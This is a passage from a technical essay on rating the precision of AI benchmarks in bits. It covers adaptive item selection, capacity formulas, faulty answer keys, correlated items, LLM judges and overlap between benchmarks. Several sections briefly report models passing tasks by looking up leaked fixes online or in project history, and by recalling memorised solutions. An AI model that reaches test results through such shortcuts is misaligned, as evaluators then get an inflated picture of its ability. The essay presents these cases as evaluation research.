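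The proof considers the worst case, in which a model improves only at some difficulties. This cannot happen under the logistic model that Sun and colleagues used to estimate the difficulties, because greater ability raises the chance of success on every item. If the difficulty axis spans ten units, a gap of 0.16 of the axis is 1.6 units wide, so a model in the middle of it is 0.8 units from the nearest item on either side. With a discrimination of 1, an item at that distance still provides 86% of its maximum information. Gaps therefore matter mostly for progress that a single ability does not capture, as when training teaches a model one particular technique.

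Sun and colleagues also tried to fill the gaps. They had a language model rewrite existing items repeatedly, estimated the difficulty of each version, and kept the version closest to the middle of a gap. On eight benchmarks, adding three such items reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Perfectly placed items would have reduced it by 35%.

### Choosing items for each model

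If the most informative items differ from model to model, an evaluator can give each model its own test. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) adapted a procedure from computerized exams. They used the published results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item in six benchmarks. Every new model starts with the same item. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused item with the highest information at that ability. The next item is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.

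Hofmann and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of six language models, most with about 7 billion parameters. To measure noise, they added up the sizes of all the rises and falls in a model's score between successive checkpoints and divided the total by the score's overall change during training. A score that only rises gives a value of about 1. The table shows averages over the six models and six benchmarks.

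| Items per benchmark | Random items, scored by accuracy | Random items, scored by ability | Items chosen by information, scored by ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Ten well-chosen items give about as steady a score as 500 random ones. If these values are roughly proportional to noise, choosing items by information and scoring by ability gains 1.6 bits at 50 items and 1.1 bits at 500. Most of the gain comes from choosing the items. Scoring random items by ability helps less, and with 500 items it makes the score slightly noisier.

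Scoring by ability also makes a model's rank on one benchmark a better predictor of its rank on another that tests a similar capability. Hofmann and colleagues found that with 50 items, the average error in predicted rank was 15.2 places for accuracy on random items, 11.1 for ability on random items and 8.8 for the full method. Accuracy counts every item equally, whereas the ability estimate gives little weight to items with low discrimination, many of which have wrong answer keys. The full method also rarely selects mislabeled items. In a test of 100 MMLU questions, it selected an average of 0.01 mislabeled questions, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

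The method can also keep a benchmark useful for longer. Over the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items did not improve consistently, while its estimated ability on 500 selected items kept rising. The evaluator can set a target precision instead of a fixed number of items. Hofmann and colleagues stopped a test once the standard error of ability fell below the average gap between neighboring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in one model's training and more than 80 midway through. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety benchmarks.

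Item difficulties have to be estimated from the results of existing models, which limits the method at the frontier. If none of the earlier models solved an item, the data show that it is hard but not how hard, so all such items get practically the same difficulty. A new model that surpasses the earlier ones soon has only these items left to solve. Ho and colleagues have a similar problem with whole benchmarks, and think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models score well on them. The precision curve is therefore least certain at its upper end, where the newest models are.

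### From the curve back to one number

A curve is harder to compare than a single rating, but it can be converted into one. Over a short stretch of ability dθ, the standard error is 1/√I(θ), so the stretch is √I(θ) dθ standard errors long. Adding up all the stretches gives the length of the whole range in standard errors, which plays the role of full scale/σ in the converter formulas. The corresponding number of bits is the benchmark's capacity, the most that its results can reveal about a model's ability:

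capacity ≈ log2 ∫ √( I(θ) / 2πe ) dθ.

This again has the form log2(full scale / kσ), with k equal to √(2πe), or about 4.13, which is between the values for ENOB (3.46) and noise-free resolution (6.6).

The constant comes from the uncertainty of a Gaussian quantity, ½ log2(2πe v) for a variance of v. After the test, the variance of a model's ability is about 1/I(θ). Let f(θ) describe how models' abilities are distributed before the test. Subtracting the average uncertainty after the test from the uncertainty before it gives

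mutual information ≈ ∫ f(θ) log2( √(I(θ)/2πe) / f(θ) ) dθ.

This is largest, and equals the capacity, when f(θ) is proportional to √I(θ), a distribution statisticians call Jeffreys' prior. *Jeffreys' prior is asymptotically least favorable under entropy risk* (Barron and Clarke, 1995) describes it, in a general setting, as the distribution that leaves the most to learn from a large amount of data. *Mutual information, Fisher information, and population coding* (Brunel and Nadal, 1998) connects mutual information with Fisher information for large groups of neurons that respond to a stimulus.

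For n equally difficult items, I(θ) is na²P(1 − P). Since dP = aP(1 − P) dθ, the integral becomes

∫ √I(θ) dθ = √n ∫ dP / √(P(1 − P)), taken from P = 0 to P = 1, = π√n,

and so

capacity ≈ ½ log2( πn / 2e ).

With 500 items, the range is 70 standard errors long and the capacity is 4.1 bits, slightly more than the 3.7 bits from the ENOB formula for a benchmark of this size. The items' discrimination doesn't affect the capacity, because more discriminating items measure more precisely but over a proportionally narrower range. Stretching the ability scale doesn't change the capacity either, so the objection that the scale is arbitrary doesn't apply.

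In *Optimal Stimulus and Noise Distributions for Information Transmission via Suprathreshold Stochastic Resonance*, McDonnell, Stocks and Abbott (2007) derived the same formula for an array of identical detectors, each with its own noise, whose responses are added into one count. They note that such an array converts a continuous signal into a digital one. Their result holds for noise of any shape, so it does not depend on the logistic curve. Without noise, the capacity would equal the nominal resolution, which is 9.0 bits for 500 items.

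A benchmark reaches its capacity only with the most favorable mix of models. If the items are equally difficult, 41% of the models in that mix score below 10% or above 90%, where accuracy is least noisy. If models are instead spread evenly over all accuracies, McDonnell and colleagues' formulas give ½ log2(ne/2π) bits for n items, or 3.9 bits for 500 items.

Integrating over the whole range also hides the trade-off between width and precision. The benchmark with spread difficulties has a capacity of 4.4 bits, and the one with equal difficulties has 4.1. For models with abilities between −1 and 1, however, the same integral gives 1.8 bits for spread difficulties and 2.4 for equal ones. Capacity, like the bit rating, should therefore be reported with the range it covers.

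The formula is also approximate. It assumes that items are independent once a model's ability is known, and correlated errors would lower the result. It also assumes that the error is small compared with the range. For models between 45% and 55% accuracy on 500 items, it gives 0.1 bits, while the information form that adds 1 to the ratio of variances gives 0.7. In other cases, Fisher information may overstate mutual information, and Wei and Stocker (2016) conclude that it gives an approximation, not a bound. According to *Fisher and Shannon Information in Finite Neural Populations* (2012), it can mislead for fewer than about 50 neurons, which would be a concern for a benchmark as small as AIME. But in a simple case with 30 equally difficult items and evenly spread accuracies, the approximation gives 1.85 bits, compared with 1.92 from McDonnell and colleagues' exact formula.

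### Bit scales rate the test taker

Psychometrics has another measure in bits, Wallmark and colleagues' bit scale, which is easy to confuse with a bit rating. The bit scale scores the people who take a test. It uses the entropy of each item, which is the average uncertainty about how a person of a given ability will respond. For an item scored right or wrong, the entropy is zero when success or failure is certain and one bit when the chances are even. A test taker's score is the sum, over all items, of every rise and fall in entropy as ability increases from the lowest level to theirs, with falls counted as positive.

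Wallmark and colleagues introduced the scale because latent abilities have no natural unit. They fitted several models to 38,068 people's answers to the quantitative part of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test. The best performers had abilities of about 4 in one model and more than 1,000 in another, but their bit scores were similar in both.

An item that the weakest test takers always miss and the strongest always solve adds two bits to the scale, because its entropy rises from zero to one bit and then falls back to zero as ability increases. The strongest model would therefore score 1,000 bits on a benchmark of 500 such items and 2,000 bits on a benchmark of 1,000. If the items were equally difficult, doubling their number from 500 to 1,000 would raise the benchmark's capacity only from 4.1 bits to 4.6.

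## The case that one rating hides the faults that matter most

A rating in bits measures the size of an instrument's errors but not their cause. Engineers have raised this objection for decades. In *Effective Bits* (1984), written when the measure was just gaining acceptance, Linnenbrink pointed out that converters with the same rating can respond very differently to the same input.

In *ENOB Isn’t Always The Best Figure Of Merit* (Electronic Design, 2011), Rick Downs of the chip maker Maxim Integrated simulates two 16-bit converters, each with 13.8 effective bits. One has perfectly even steps but adds random noise. The other has little noise, but its output strays from a straight line by up to two steps. By the averaging rule, taking the mean of sixteen records would raise the noisy converter to about 15.8 bits and leave the nonlinear one at about 13.8. A buyer who can average records should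 choose the noisy converter, but the identical ratings don't show that. Downs wishes engineers would not consider ENOB at all, and advises buyers to check separate figures for noise, harmonic distortion and nonlinearity.

Some faults do not lower the rating. The sine-wave test fits a new amplitude and phase at every frequency, so it cannot detect whether an oscilloscope shrinks or delays some frequencies more than others. Saponas (2018), in *Digitzer Specifications*, shows three oscilloscopes that have the same effective bits but differ in this way, so they would draw the same pulse in different shapes. Nuccio and Spataro (2002), in *Can the effective number of bits be useful to assess the measurement*, used software to test whether an instrument's measurement uncertainty can be estimated from ENOB, and found that the estimate can be too small. One likely reason is that ENOB also ignores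 gain and offset errors.

### Which errors average away

Benchmarks have the same mixture of errors. The table shows which of them a larger evaluation would reduce if the added items came from the same source and had the same flaws.

| Source of error | More runs on the same items | More items of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| The model's random choice of words | Less error | Less error |
| The choice of items | No change | Less error |
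| Crashes and lost connections | A steadier score, but still too low | A steadier score, but still too low |
| Memory and time limits | No change | No change |
| Faulty answer keys and grading scripts | No change | No change in the average loss |
| Contamination (test items that the model saw in training) | No change | No change |

Crashes are a mixed case because they occur at random but can only lower a score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that connection failures made 21 of 290 mathematics problems (7%) count as wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even after at least ten retries each. The score's standard error was 2 points. The failures probably lowered the score only slightly, because the model solved just 10% of all problems and so would have solved about two of the 21. For a model that solves 90%, the same failures would lower the score by more than 6 points.

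Computing resources can also change what a benchmark measures. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in six setups that differed only in their resource limits. The strictest setup stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory, and infrastructure faults ended 5.8% of tasks. Tripling the limits reduced this to 2.1% without significantly changing the score, because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Removing the limits reduced the faults by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, because the model could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than under the strictest setup.

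These limits do not affect all models equally. On one statistics task, some models first install the usual data-science packages and run out of memory, while others implement the mathematics themselves and succeed. In a smaller test on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, scores differed by 1.54 points between the standard memory and five times as much. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such benchmarks unless the developers have documented and matched their setups.

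A fault that lowers all models' scores by the same amount cancels when an evaluator subtracts one score from another, much as a constant offset leaves a converter's ENOB unchanged, but a fault that affects models unequally changes the gap between their scores. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, studied SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of software tasks taken from real projects. Agents could look up a task's original fix online or in the project's history. When Cursor closed off these sources, Claude Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between them grew from 12.4 points to 19.0.

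Cursor also found that Opus had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, or on about 55% of all tasks. Opus's score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking. Counting all those successes as suspicious would greatly overstate how distorted the score was in this case.

### What faulty items cost in bits

The first version of Epoch AI's FrontierMath had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the organization corrected 123 of them and removed 5 in June 2026, or 43% in all. If no answer to a faulty problem could count as correct, a perfect model would have scored 57% on the first version. The range of possible scores would then be 57% of its full size, which would lower the effective number of bits by 0.8 if the noise stayed the same, since log2(0.57) is −0.8.

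But the noise also shrinks, because a problem that every model fails adds no variation. Epoch AI kept ten of the 300 problems public and scored models on the other 290, of which about 165 would have been sound. For a model that solves half of the sound problems, the standard error of the overall score is 0.57 × √(0.25/165), or 2.2 points, compared with 2.9 points if all 290 were sound. The bit rating over the attainable range is 2.9 bits instead of 3.3, a loss of only 0.4. Deleting the faulty problems would cause the same loss.

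The loss is larger for a reader who does not know about the errors. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the first version. This would be 88% of the attainable maximum, although it looks like the middle of the range, where a benchmark is most precise. If the sound problems are equally difficult, the Fisher information is about a quarter of what the reader would calculate from 50% on 290 problems. The standard error of the model's ability is therefore about twice as large as it appears, a loss of one bit. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that scores are rescaled for its capabilities index so that the attainable maximum is 1. This corrects the mistake of reading 50% as the middle of the range, but it cannot replace the faulty problems.

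Running a model repeatedly did not reveal FrontierMath's faulty problems. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Greg Burnham ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times. One run solved 29% of them and all 32 together solved 46%, but the last doubling, from 16 runs to 32, added only 1.5 points. Burnham then drew ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 100 more times on each, and it solved none. He allowed for an error rate of 10% and concluded that another 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. Given the error rate found later, many of the problems that seemed too hard were probably faulty.

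The ceiling of 57% is an estimate. By October 2025, different models had together solved 165 of the 290 problems at least once, which is also 57%. If the ceiling were exact, they would already have solved every sound problem. That seems unlikely, because Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a much later model, scored 87% on the corrected version. Some faulty problems must have had answer keys that models could match, so the true loss of range was probably less than 0.8 bits.

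SWE-bench Pro shows more clearly that models can pass faulty items. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, yet the best score had already reached 80.3%. This is partly because some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, which human reviewers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. But they judged 34.1% of tasks broken in total, so about 25% had other main faults, and a model that failed all of these could score no more than 75%. Leaked fixes, like those Cursor found, could account for the score above that limit.

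Contamination can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review by engineers of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier OpenAI model did not consistently solve them. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Many had tests that require details missing from the task description, such as a function with a particular name. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled the software's release notes, which describe a parameter called "edit_only" that the tests require but the task description does not mention.

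A test too strict for any model to pass would only waste an item, but once models have seen the solution, the item measures how well they remember it, which may differ between models. OpenAI found signs that all three models it probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had seen solutions. Running the benchmark again would measure the effect of memory more precisely but would not remove it.

### A rating that counts distortion

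To include distortion in a benchmark's rating, as SINAD does for a converter, an evaluator needs to know what each model should have scored. Unlike an engineer, who knows the shape of the test signal, the evaluator has to predict that score from the model's results on other benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a suitable method. It uses the S-shaped curves of Ho and colleagues and chooses each model's capability to minimize the squared prediction errors.

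The difference between the actual and the predicted score corresponds to the residual that remains after fitting a sine wave. Its rms value over many models, σ_total, combines noise with every fault that affects some models more than others, including selective publication of a developer's best variants. One could then calculate

distortion-inclusive rating = log2( full scale / (σ_total × √12) )

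distortion² = σ_total² − σ².

Suppose scores on a 500-item benchmark scatter around their predictions by 5 points. With the usual σ of 2.24 points, distortion accounts for √(25 − 5), or about 4.5 points. The rating over the full range falls from 3.7 bits to 2.5. Quadrupling the items to 2,000 would normally add one bit, but here it would add only about 0.1 because the distortion remains.

If the benchmark being rated is also used to estimate the models' capabilities, each prediction moves towards the score it is meant to check. For a model with only four equally weighted scores, the minimum that Epoch AI requires, this reduces the scatter of scores around their predictions by about 13%, which adds 0.2 bits to the rating. Leaving the benchmark out of the fit removes this bias, but the prediction then uses only three scores, and its error increases the scatter.

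Another difficulty is that the formula would give a negative squared distortion for FrontierMath Tier 4. A score of 50% on it corresponds to a capability known to within 0.75 index points, as calculated above, which implies a scatter of about 3.8 percentage points. But with fewer than 50 problems, the standard error from sampling items is about 7 points. The scatter is smaller partly because all models answer the same problems, so they share part of the sampling error and the fitted difficulty absorbs it. Weak models also score close to zero, where scores vary little. The σ in the subtraction should therefore include only the noise that models do not share, measured over the same range of scores.

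The method also doesn't detect faults that many benchmarks share. If a model has seen the answers to most of the benchmarks, its estimated capability is too high, so the method predicts inflated scores that match the model's actual ones. Epoch AI warns that its index can overestimate models whose developers optimize for particular benchmarks, and mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

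### One user's distortion is another's signal

Scatter around a predicted score can also reflect a real skill. For Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

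The first component captured about half the variation and gave all benchmarks positive weights, so it resembles general capability. The second was high for models that did well at operating a computer and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 had the lowest, so Burnham named this component "Claudiness".

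The statistical evidence for it was borderline. The second component was only about as large as expected in random data, and the analysis had to fill in missing scores from similar models. But later results support a real difference. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software benchmarks, and worse in mathematics, than their general capability predicted. For two recent models, the mathematics gap was less than one index point.

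The choice of benchmarks can reverse a ranking. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra had 166 points on the general index in September 2026, two more than Claude Fable 5.1. On the version that uses only software benchmarks, Claude led 167 to 164. Someone measuring general capability would treat this five-point swing as distortion in the software benchmarks, while a company choosing a coding assistant would consider it part of the signal.

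The same benchmark can therefore have two correct ratings. Suppose a benchmark of 500 coding items has a noise variance of 5. Differences in general capability give models' scores a standard deviation of 8 points, and differences in coding skill add an independent 4 points. A user interested in general capability has a signal variance of 64 and counts the variance of 16 from coding skill as error. A user interested in coding counts both as signal, for a variance of 80.

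information about general capability = ½ log2( 1 + 64/(16 + 5) ) = 1.0 bits

information about coding = ½ log2( 1 + 80/5 ) = 2.0 bits

Anyone giving a rating that includes distortion would have to state which capability it refers to, as well as its range and noise. Even then, the scatter alone cannot separate coding skill from leaked coding answers. Composer 2.5 lost more than 20 points when Cursor closed off the leaks, so before that it would have looked like a better programmer than it was. Detecting such an error requires an experiment like Cursor's or an inspection of the items.

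### Noise and distortion as separate figures

A defender of bit ratings can reply that a rating was never meant to establish validity, meaning that a test measures what its users think it measures. Reliability and error bars do not establish it either. Saponas lists many faults that effective bits miss, but still considers effective bits a valid way to compare two oscilloscopes under the conditions in which the buyer will use them, because no other easily compared figure sums up so many errors.

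Engineers can also break the total error down by source. Knierim looks for patterns in the residuals of the sine-wave test. Fitting sine waves at two and three times the signal's frequency measures harmonic distortion, and larger errors where the signal is steepest indicate timing jitter. Any error that fits no pattern is probably random noise or unevenness in the steps. Knierim then plots a separate effective-bits curve for each source.

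A benchmark's publisher could do something similar by grouping residuals by developer, repeating runs with other resource limits and rescoring models without the suspect items. The entry for the example above might then read "3.7 bits from item sampling, 2.5 bits with distortion, relative to general capability, over 0–100% accuracy", followed by the share of items with known faults. A noise rating may still be useful when that share is large. For example, after Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath's problems, all scores rose but the ranking of the models stayed similar.

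The distortion figure would be much less certain than the noise figure, because it depends on how thoroughly people have checked the items. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, but the eventual figure was 43%. Three experts reviewed each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified before its release, and OpenAI still found faults later. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation when it audited SWE-bench Pro too.

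Two audits of the same items can also disagree. OpenAI's automated review, with a final check by a researcher, found 27.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks broken, while the human reviewers found 34.1% broken. But even if every broken task reduced the usable range, the two estimates would imply losses of 0.46 and 0.60 bits. They differ by 0.14 bits, much less than either differs from the zero loss implied by assuming no faults.

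## How much precision more questions, runs and benchmarks add

The averaging rule, by which four times as much data adds one bit, assumes that errors are independent. If they are, an evaluator with enough money could make any benchmark as precise as needed. When errors are correlated, each new question partly repeats the error of earlier ones, and precision approaches a ceiling. How soon it levels off depends on whether the evaluator adds questions, runs, judges or whole benchmarks.

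### Correlated questions

If a model is better at geometry than expected from its general mathematical ability, it will do better than expected on most of a benchmark's geometry problems. The difference between its actual and expected results on an item is called a residual, and the residuals of the geometry problems are correlated.

Let each residual have variance v, and let ρ be the average correlation between the residuals of two different items. The variance of the sum over n items consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so it is nv + n(n − 1)ρv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With independent items it would be v/n, so n correlated items are only as precise as a smaller number of independent ones:

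effective item count = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As the number of items n grows, the effective number of independent items approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between items. Even a correlation of 0.01 limits a benchmark to the precision of 100 independent items.

In a 2026 analysis of 70 models' results on about 1,000 items from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ rose roughly linearly with n, as it should if the formula holds. The slope gave a ρ of about 0.0008 and a ceiling of about 1,260 independent items. The 1,000 items therefore count as about 556 independent items, a loss of 0.4 bits. Going from 1,000 items to 4,000 would add 0.4 bits instead of the one bit that independent items would add, and going from 4,000 to 16,000 would add only 0.14.

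At 50% accuracy over the full range, the bit rating is ½ log2(n/3). Using the effective count for n gives the 1,000 items a rating of 3.8 bits instead of 4.2. Adding more items of the same kind, however many, would not raise the rating above about 4.4 bits. These figures are approximate because ρ describes errors in estimated ability, while the rating describes errors in accuracy.

The ceiling is uncertain. Two other ways of estimating ρ from the same data gave 0.0013 and 0.0019, which would put the ceiling at roughly 750 or 520 items. Estimates from small sets of items are less certain. With 200 items, the estimate of ρ was 0.0015 ± 0.0010, so the ceiling could plausibly be from 400 to 2,000 items, and the maximum rating from 3.5 to 4.7 bits. A benchmark designer therefore can't learn much from a small pilot set about when more questions will stop helping.

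Other benchmarks appear to have much lower ceilings. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports average residual correlations for five of them, each based on several thousand models, and describes the correlations as close to zero. The table shows the formula's results for these correlations.

| Benchmark | Items | Average residual correlation | Effective items | Ceiling | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
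| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 0.0008 | 556 | 1,250 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 0.002 | 362 | 500 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 0.004 | 239 | 250 | 2.3 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.007 | 126 | 143 | 1.5 |
| ARC | 839 | 0.011 | 82 | 91 | 1.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 0.011 | 80 | 91 | 1.5 |

HellaSwag loses the most because it has nearly 16 million pairs of items, so even a tiny average correlation has a large total effect. The figures are rough. On Omni-MATH, a plain average of the correlations was more than twice the estimate from the slope, so the five ceilings may be too low. They could instead be too high, because fitting ability to the same items lowers the residual correlations. Hardy and colleagues also found leftover dependence between items on the Open LLM Leaderboard under every statistical structure they tried. They add that many of the leaderboard's models are modified copies of a few base models,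 so its thousands of entries provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

The ceiling applies only when the added items are of the same kind as the existing ones. Suppose a benchmark covers 25 topics equally, and residuals have a correlation of 0.02 within a topic and none between topics. About 1 in 25 pairs of items shares a topic, so ρ is 0.0008, as on Omni-MATH. More questions on the same topics cannot raise the ceiling of 1,250 items, but covering 50 topics would double it.

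The precision gained from repeated runs levels off much sooner than the precision gained from more questions. Under the Beta distribution that Wang fitted, two answers from one model to the same item have a correlation of 0.5, so running one item any number of times gives at most as much information as two independent items. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with 820 items, ran every model five times and found that a single run would have produced much the same ranking.

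### The judge's share of the error

When a benchmark has no answer key, another language model often grades the answers. This judge may consistently favor some models, for instance because of their style. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, separates this error from other sources of error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that a first study estimates how much each source contributes to the variance in scores, and a second calculation then predicts how dependable the scores would be with different numbers of judges, prompts or runs.

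Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the method to about 350,000 judgments. Nine AI judges scored answers from 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt setup, on a scale from 0 to 5. They scored every answer three times. For comparisons between systems, the error variance is

V(system × item) / items + V(system × judge) / judges + V(system × item × judge) / (items × judges) + V(run) / (items × judges × runs).

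The first term reflects systems' strengths on particular items, and the second reflects judges' preferences for particular systems. The third reflects a judge's reaction to a particular answer, and the last reflects the variation when the same judge scores the same answer again. The table shows their sizes on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots. The judge and run variances follow from the reliabilities Anand reports.

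| Source of error | Variance | Error variance with 30 items, one judge, one run |
|---|---|---|
| System × item | 0.286 | 0.010 |
| System × judge | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| System × item × judge | 0.267 | 0.009 |
| Run | about 0.1 | about 0.003 |

The smallest variance, 0.029, causes the largest error because it is the only one that isn't divided by 30 when scores are averaged over 30 items. The true differences between systems have a variance of 0.044. With one judge, reliability is therefore 0.46 at 30 items and approaches 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.029), or 0.60, as the number of items grows. In the information form, this is an increase from 0.4 to 0.7 bits. The smallest gap between two systems that would be significant at the 5% level falls from 0.63 to 0.47 points. In 17 published papers that reported improvements on MT-Bench, the median improvement was 0.17 points on the same scale.

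One score per answer and judge isn't enough to separate a judge's lasting quirks from random variation between runs. Only the sum of the two variances can be estimated, which is enough to predict the error of another single-run evaluation but not how much repeating the run would help. Repeated runs can also be misleading if they return stored responses. In Anand's first attempt, the service that supplied the judges returned a stored copy of the earlier response 99.8% of the time, which made the run variance look like zero.

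Using a single judge hides an even larger error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that results from one judge with one prompt contain no variation between judges, so no statistic can estimate the judge's error from them. The split-half method has this problem because the same judge grades both halves. On MT-Bench with very many items, it would give a reliability near 1 when the true value is 0.60.

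The ceiling also depends on which judges the evaluator considers acceptable. Anand's main panel has six current models. The full panel adds a deliberately weak judge, an older judge, and a second copy of one of the six, accessed through a different provider.

| Items | Reliability ceiling, one of six current judges | Bits | Reliability ceiling, one of all nine judges | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
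| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 1.3 | 0.71 | 0.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 1.8 | 0.79 | 1.1 |
| Items Anand chose to separate systems | 0.93 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

Adding judges raises the ceiling. In Anand's tests, averaging two or three judges reduced the judge variance by the predicted factor of two or three, to within about 10%. The judges have to be different models, because calling one model through several providers adds almost no independence. A panel doesn't require more calls if the judges split the work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a benchmark that has three judges but assigns each check to only one of them. If three of Anand's six current judges split the MT-Bench items this way, the ceiling would rise from 0.80 to about 0.92 with the same number of calls.

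The ceiling also rose, to 0.986 or 3.1 bits, when Anand's judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving points. This estimate comes from only 11 systems with widely different win rates, and small gaps remained hard to detect. With one judge, the gap needed for significance was 19.1 percentage points at 30 items and 10.1 at 500. The averaging rule predicts that this increase in items would add two bits, but it added only 0.9. Even unlimited items would reduce the gap only to about 9 points. A system also won 8.6 points more often when the judge saw its answer first.

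### Why the bits of two benchmarks do not add

A second benchmark has new topics and often new judges, so it can reduce errors that adding similar questions to the first benchmark cannot. But if both measure the same ability, some of the second benchmark's information repeats the first's.

Take two benchmarks on which the variance of models' true scores is three times the noise variance. Each has a reliability of 0.75 and provides one bit. Let r be the correlation between the true scores on the two benchmarks, and let the noise be independent. The sum and the difference of the two scores are then uncorrelated, with signal variances proportional to 1 + r and 1 − r, so their information adds up:

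information from both scores = ½ log2( 1 + 3(1 + r) ) + ½ log2( 1 + 3(1 − r) ).

The first term is also the information in the average of the two scores, since averaging discards the difference.

| Correlation of true scores | Correlation of noise | Both scores | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 bits | 1.0 bits |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.6 bits | 1.4 bits |
| 1 | 0 | 1.4 bits | 1.4 bits |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 bits | 1.0 bits |

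The bits add fully only in the first row, where the benchmarks measure unrelated abilities. When the true scores have a correlation of 0.9, the second benchmark adds 0.6 bits instead of one. In the last row, the noise is correlated too, as it might be if one judge graded both benchmarks, and the second benchmark adds almost nothing.

Averaging benchmarks that agree gives a more precise score for a single ability, as long as their errors are independent. In a table of separate scores, the same overlap means each benchmark adds less information, so a profile of a model's abilities should use benchmarks that measure different things.

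### How much benchmarks overlap

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The wide range of models raises these correlations, since a model from 2019 ranks below one from 2025 on almost any test. Noise lowers them. In the example above, it would reduce a true correlation of 0.9 to an observed correlation of only 0.68.

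Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, summarize overlap in an effective number of dimensions. They split the variation between models into uncorrelated components, square the sum of the components' variances, and divide by the sum of the squared variances. If k benchmarks have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of r, this gives

effective dimensions = k / (1 + (k − 1)r²),

which has the same form as the effective item count. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, six benchmarks have 1.7 effective dimensions, the number that six benchmarks would have if r were about 0.72.

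Two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the effective dimensions by less than 0.02, yet the leading model drops to fourth place and 1,477 of the 4,576 models move more than 100 places. A second benchmark that measures nearly the same thing as the first adds little information about models' range of abilities, but it doubles the weight of what they both measure in the average.

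Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, propose a way to choose benchmarks with less overlap. They collected the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial and robotic reasoning. They then added benchmarks one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest

utility = Gini coefficient × (1 − R²),

where the Gini coefficient measures how far the benchmark spreads models apart and R² is the share of its variance that the benchmarks already chosen can explain. Four benchmarks provided 78.5% of the total utility of all 12. Where2Place, which tests pointing at locations in images, has the second-largest spread, but the procedure passed over it three times because its scores largely repeat those of the first benchmark chosen.

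Navasardyan and Davtyan warn that a low R² can reflect noise rather than a distinct ability. Noise from the choice of questions seems too small to explain their results. The other 11 benchmarks predict RealWorldQA worst, leaving 68% of its variance unexplained. RealWorldQA has 765 questions, so the noise from choosing them is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation between models is 9 points, so this noise makes up less than 4% of the variance. Differences in testing conditions could matter more, because many scores come from developers' own reports.

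The Gini coefficient is a bigger problem because, like Qian and colleagues' discriminability score, it changes when results are reported as error rates. With error rates, the first choice would be SAT, a test of reasoning about moving scenes, instead of RefSpatial-Bench, another pointing test.

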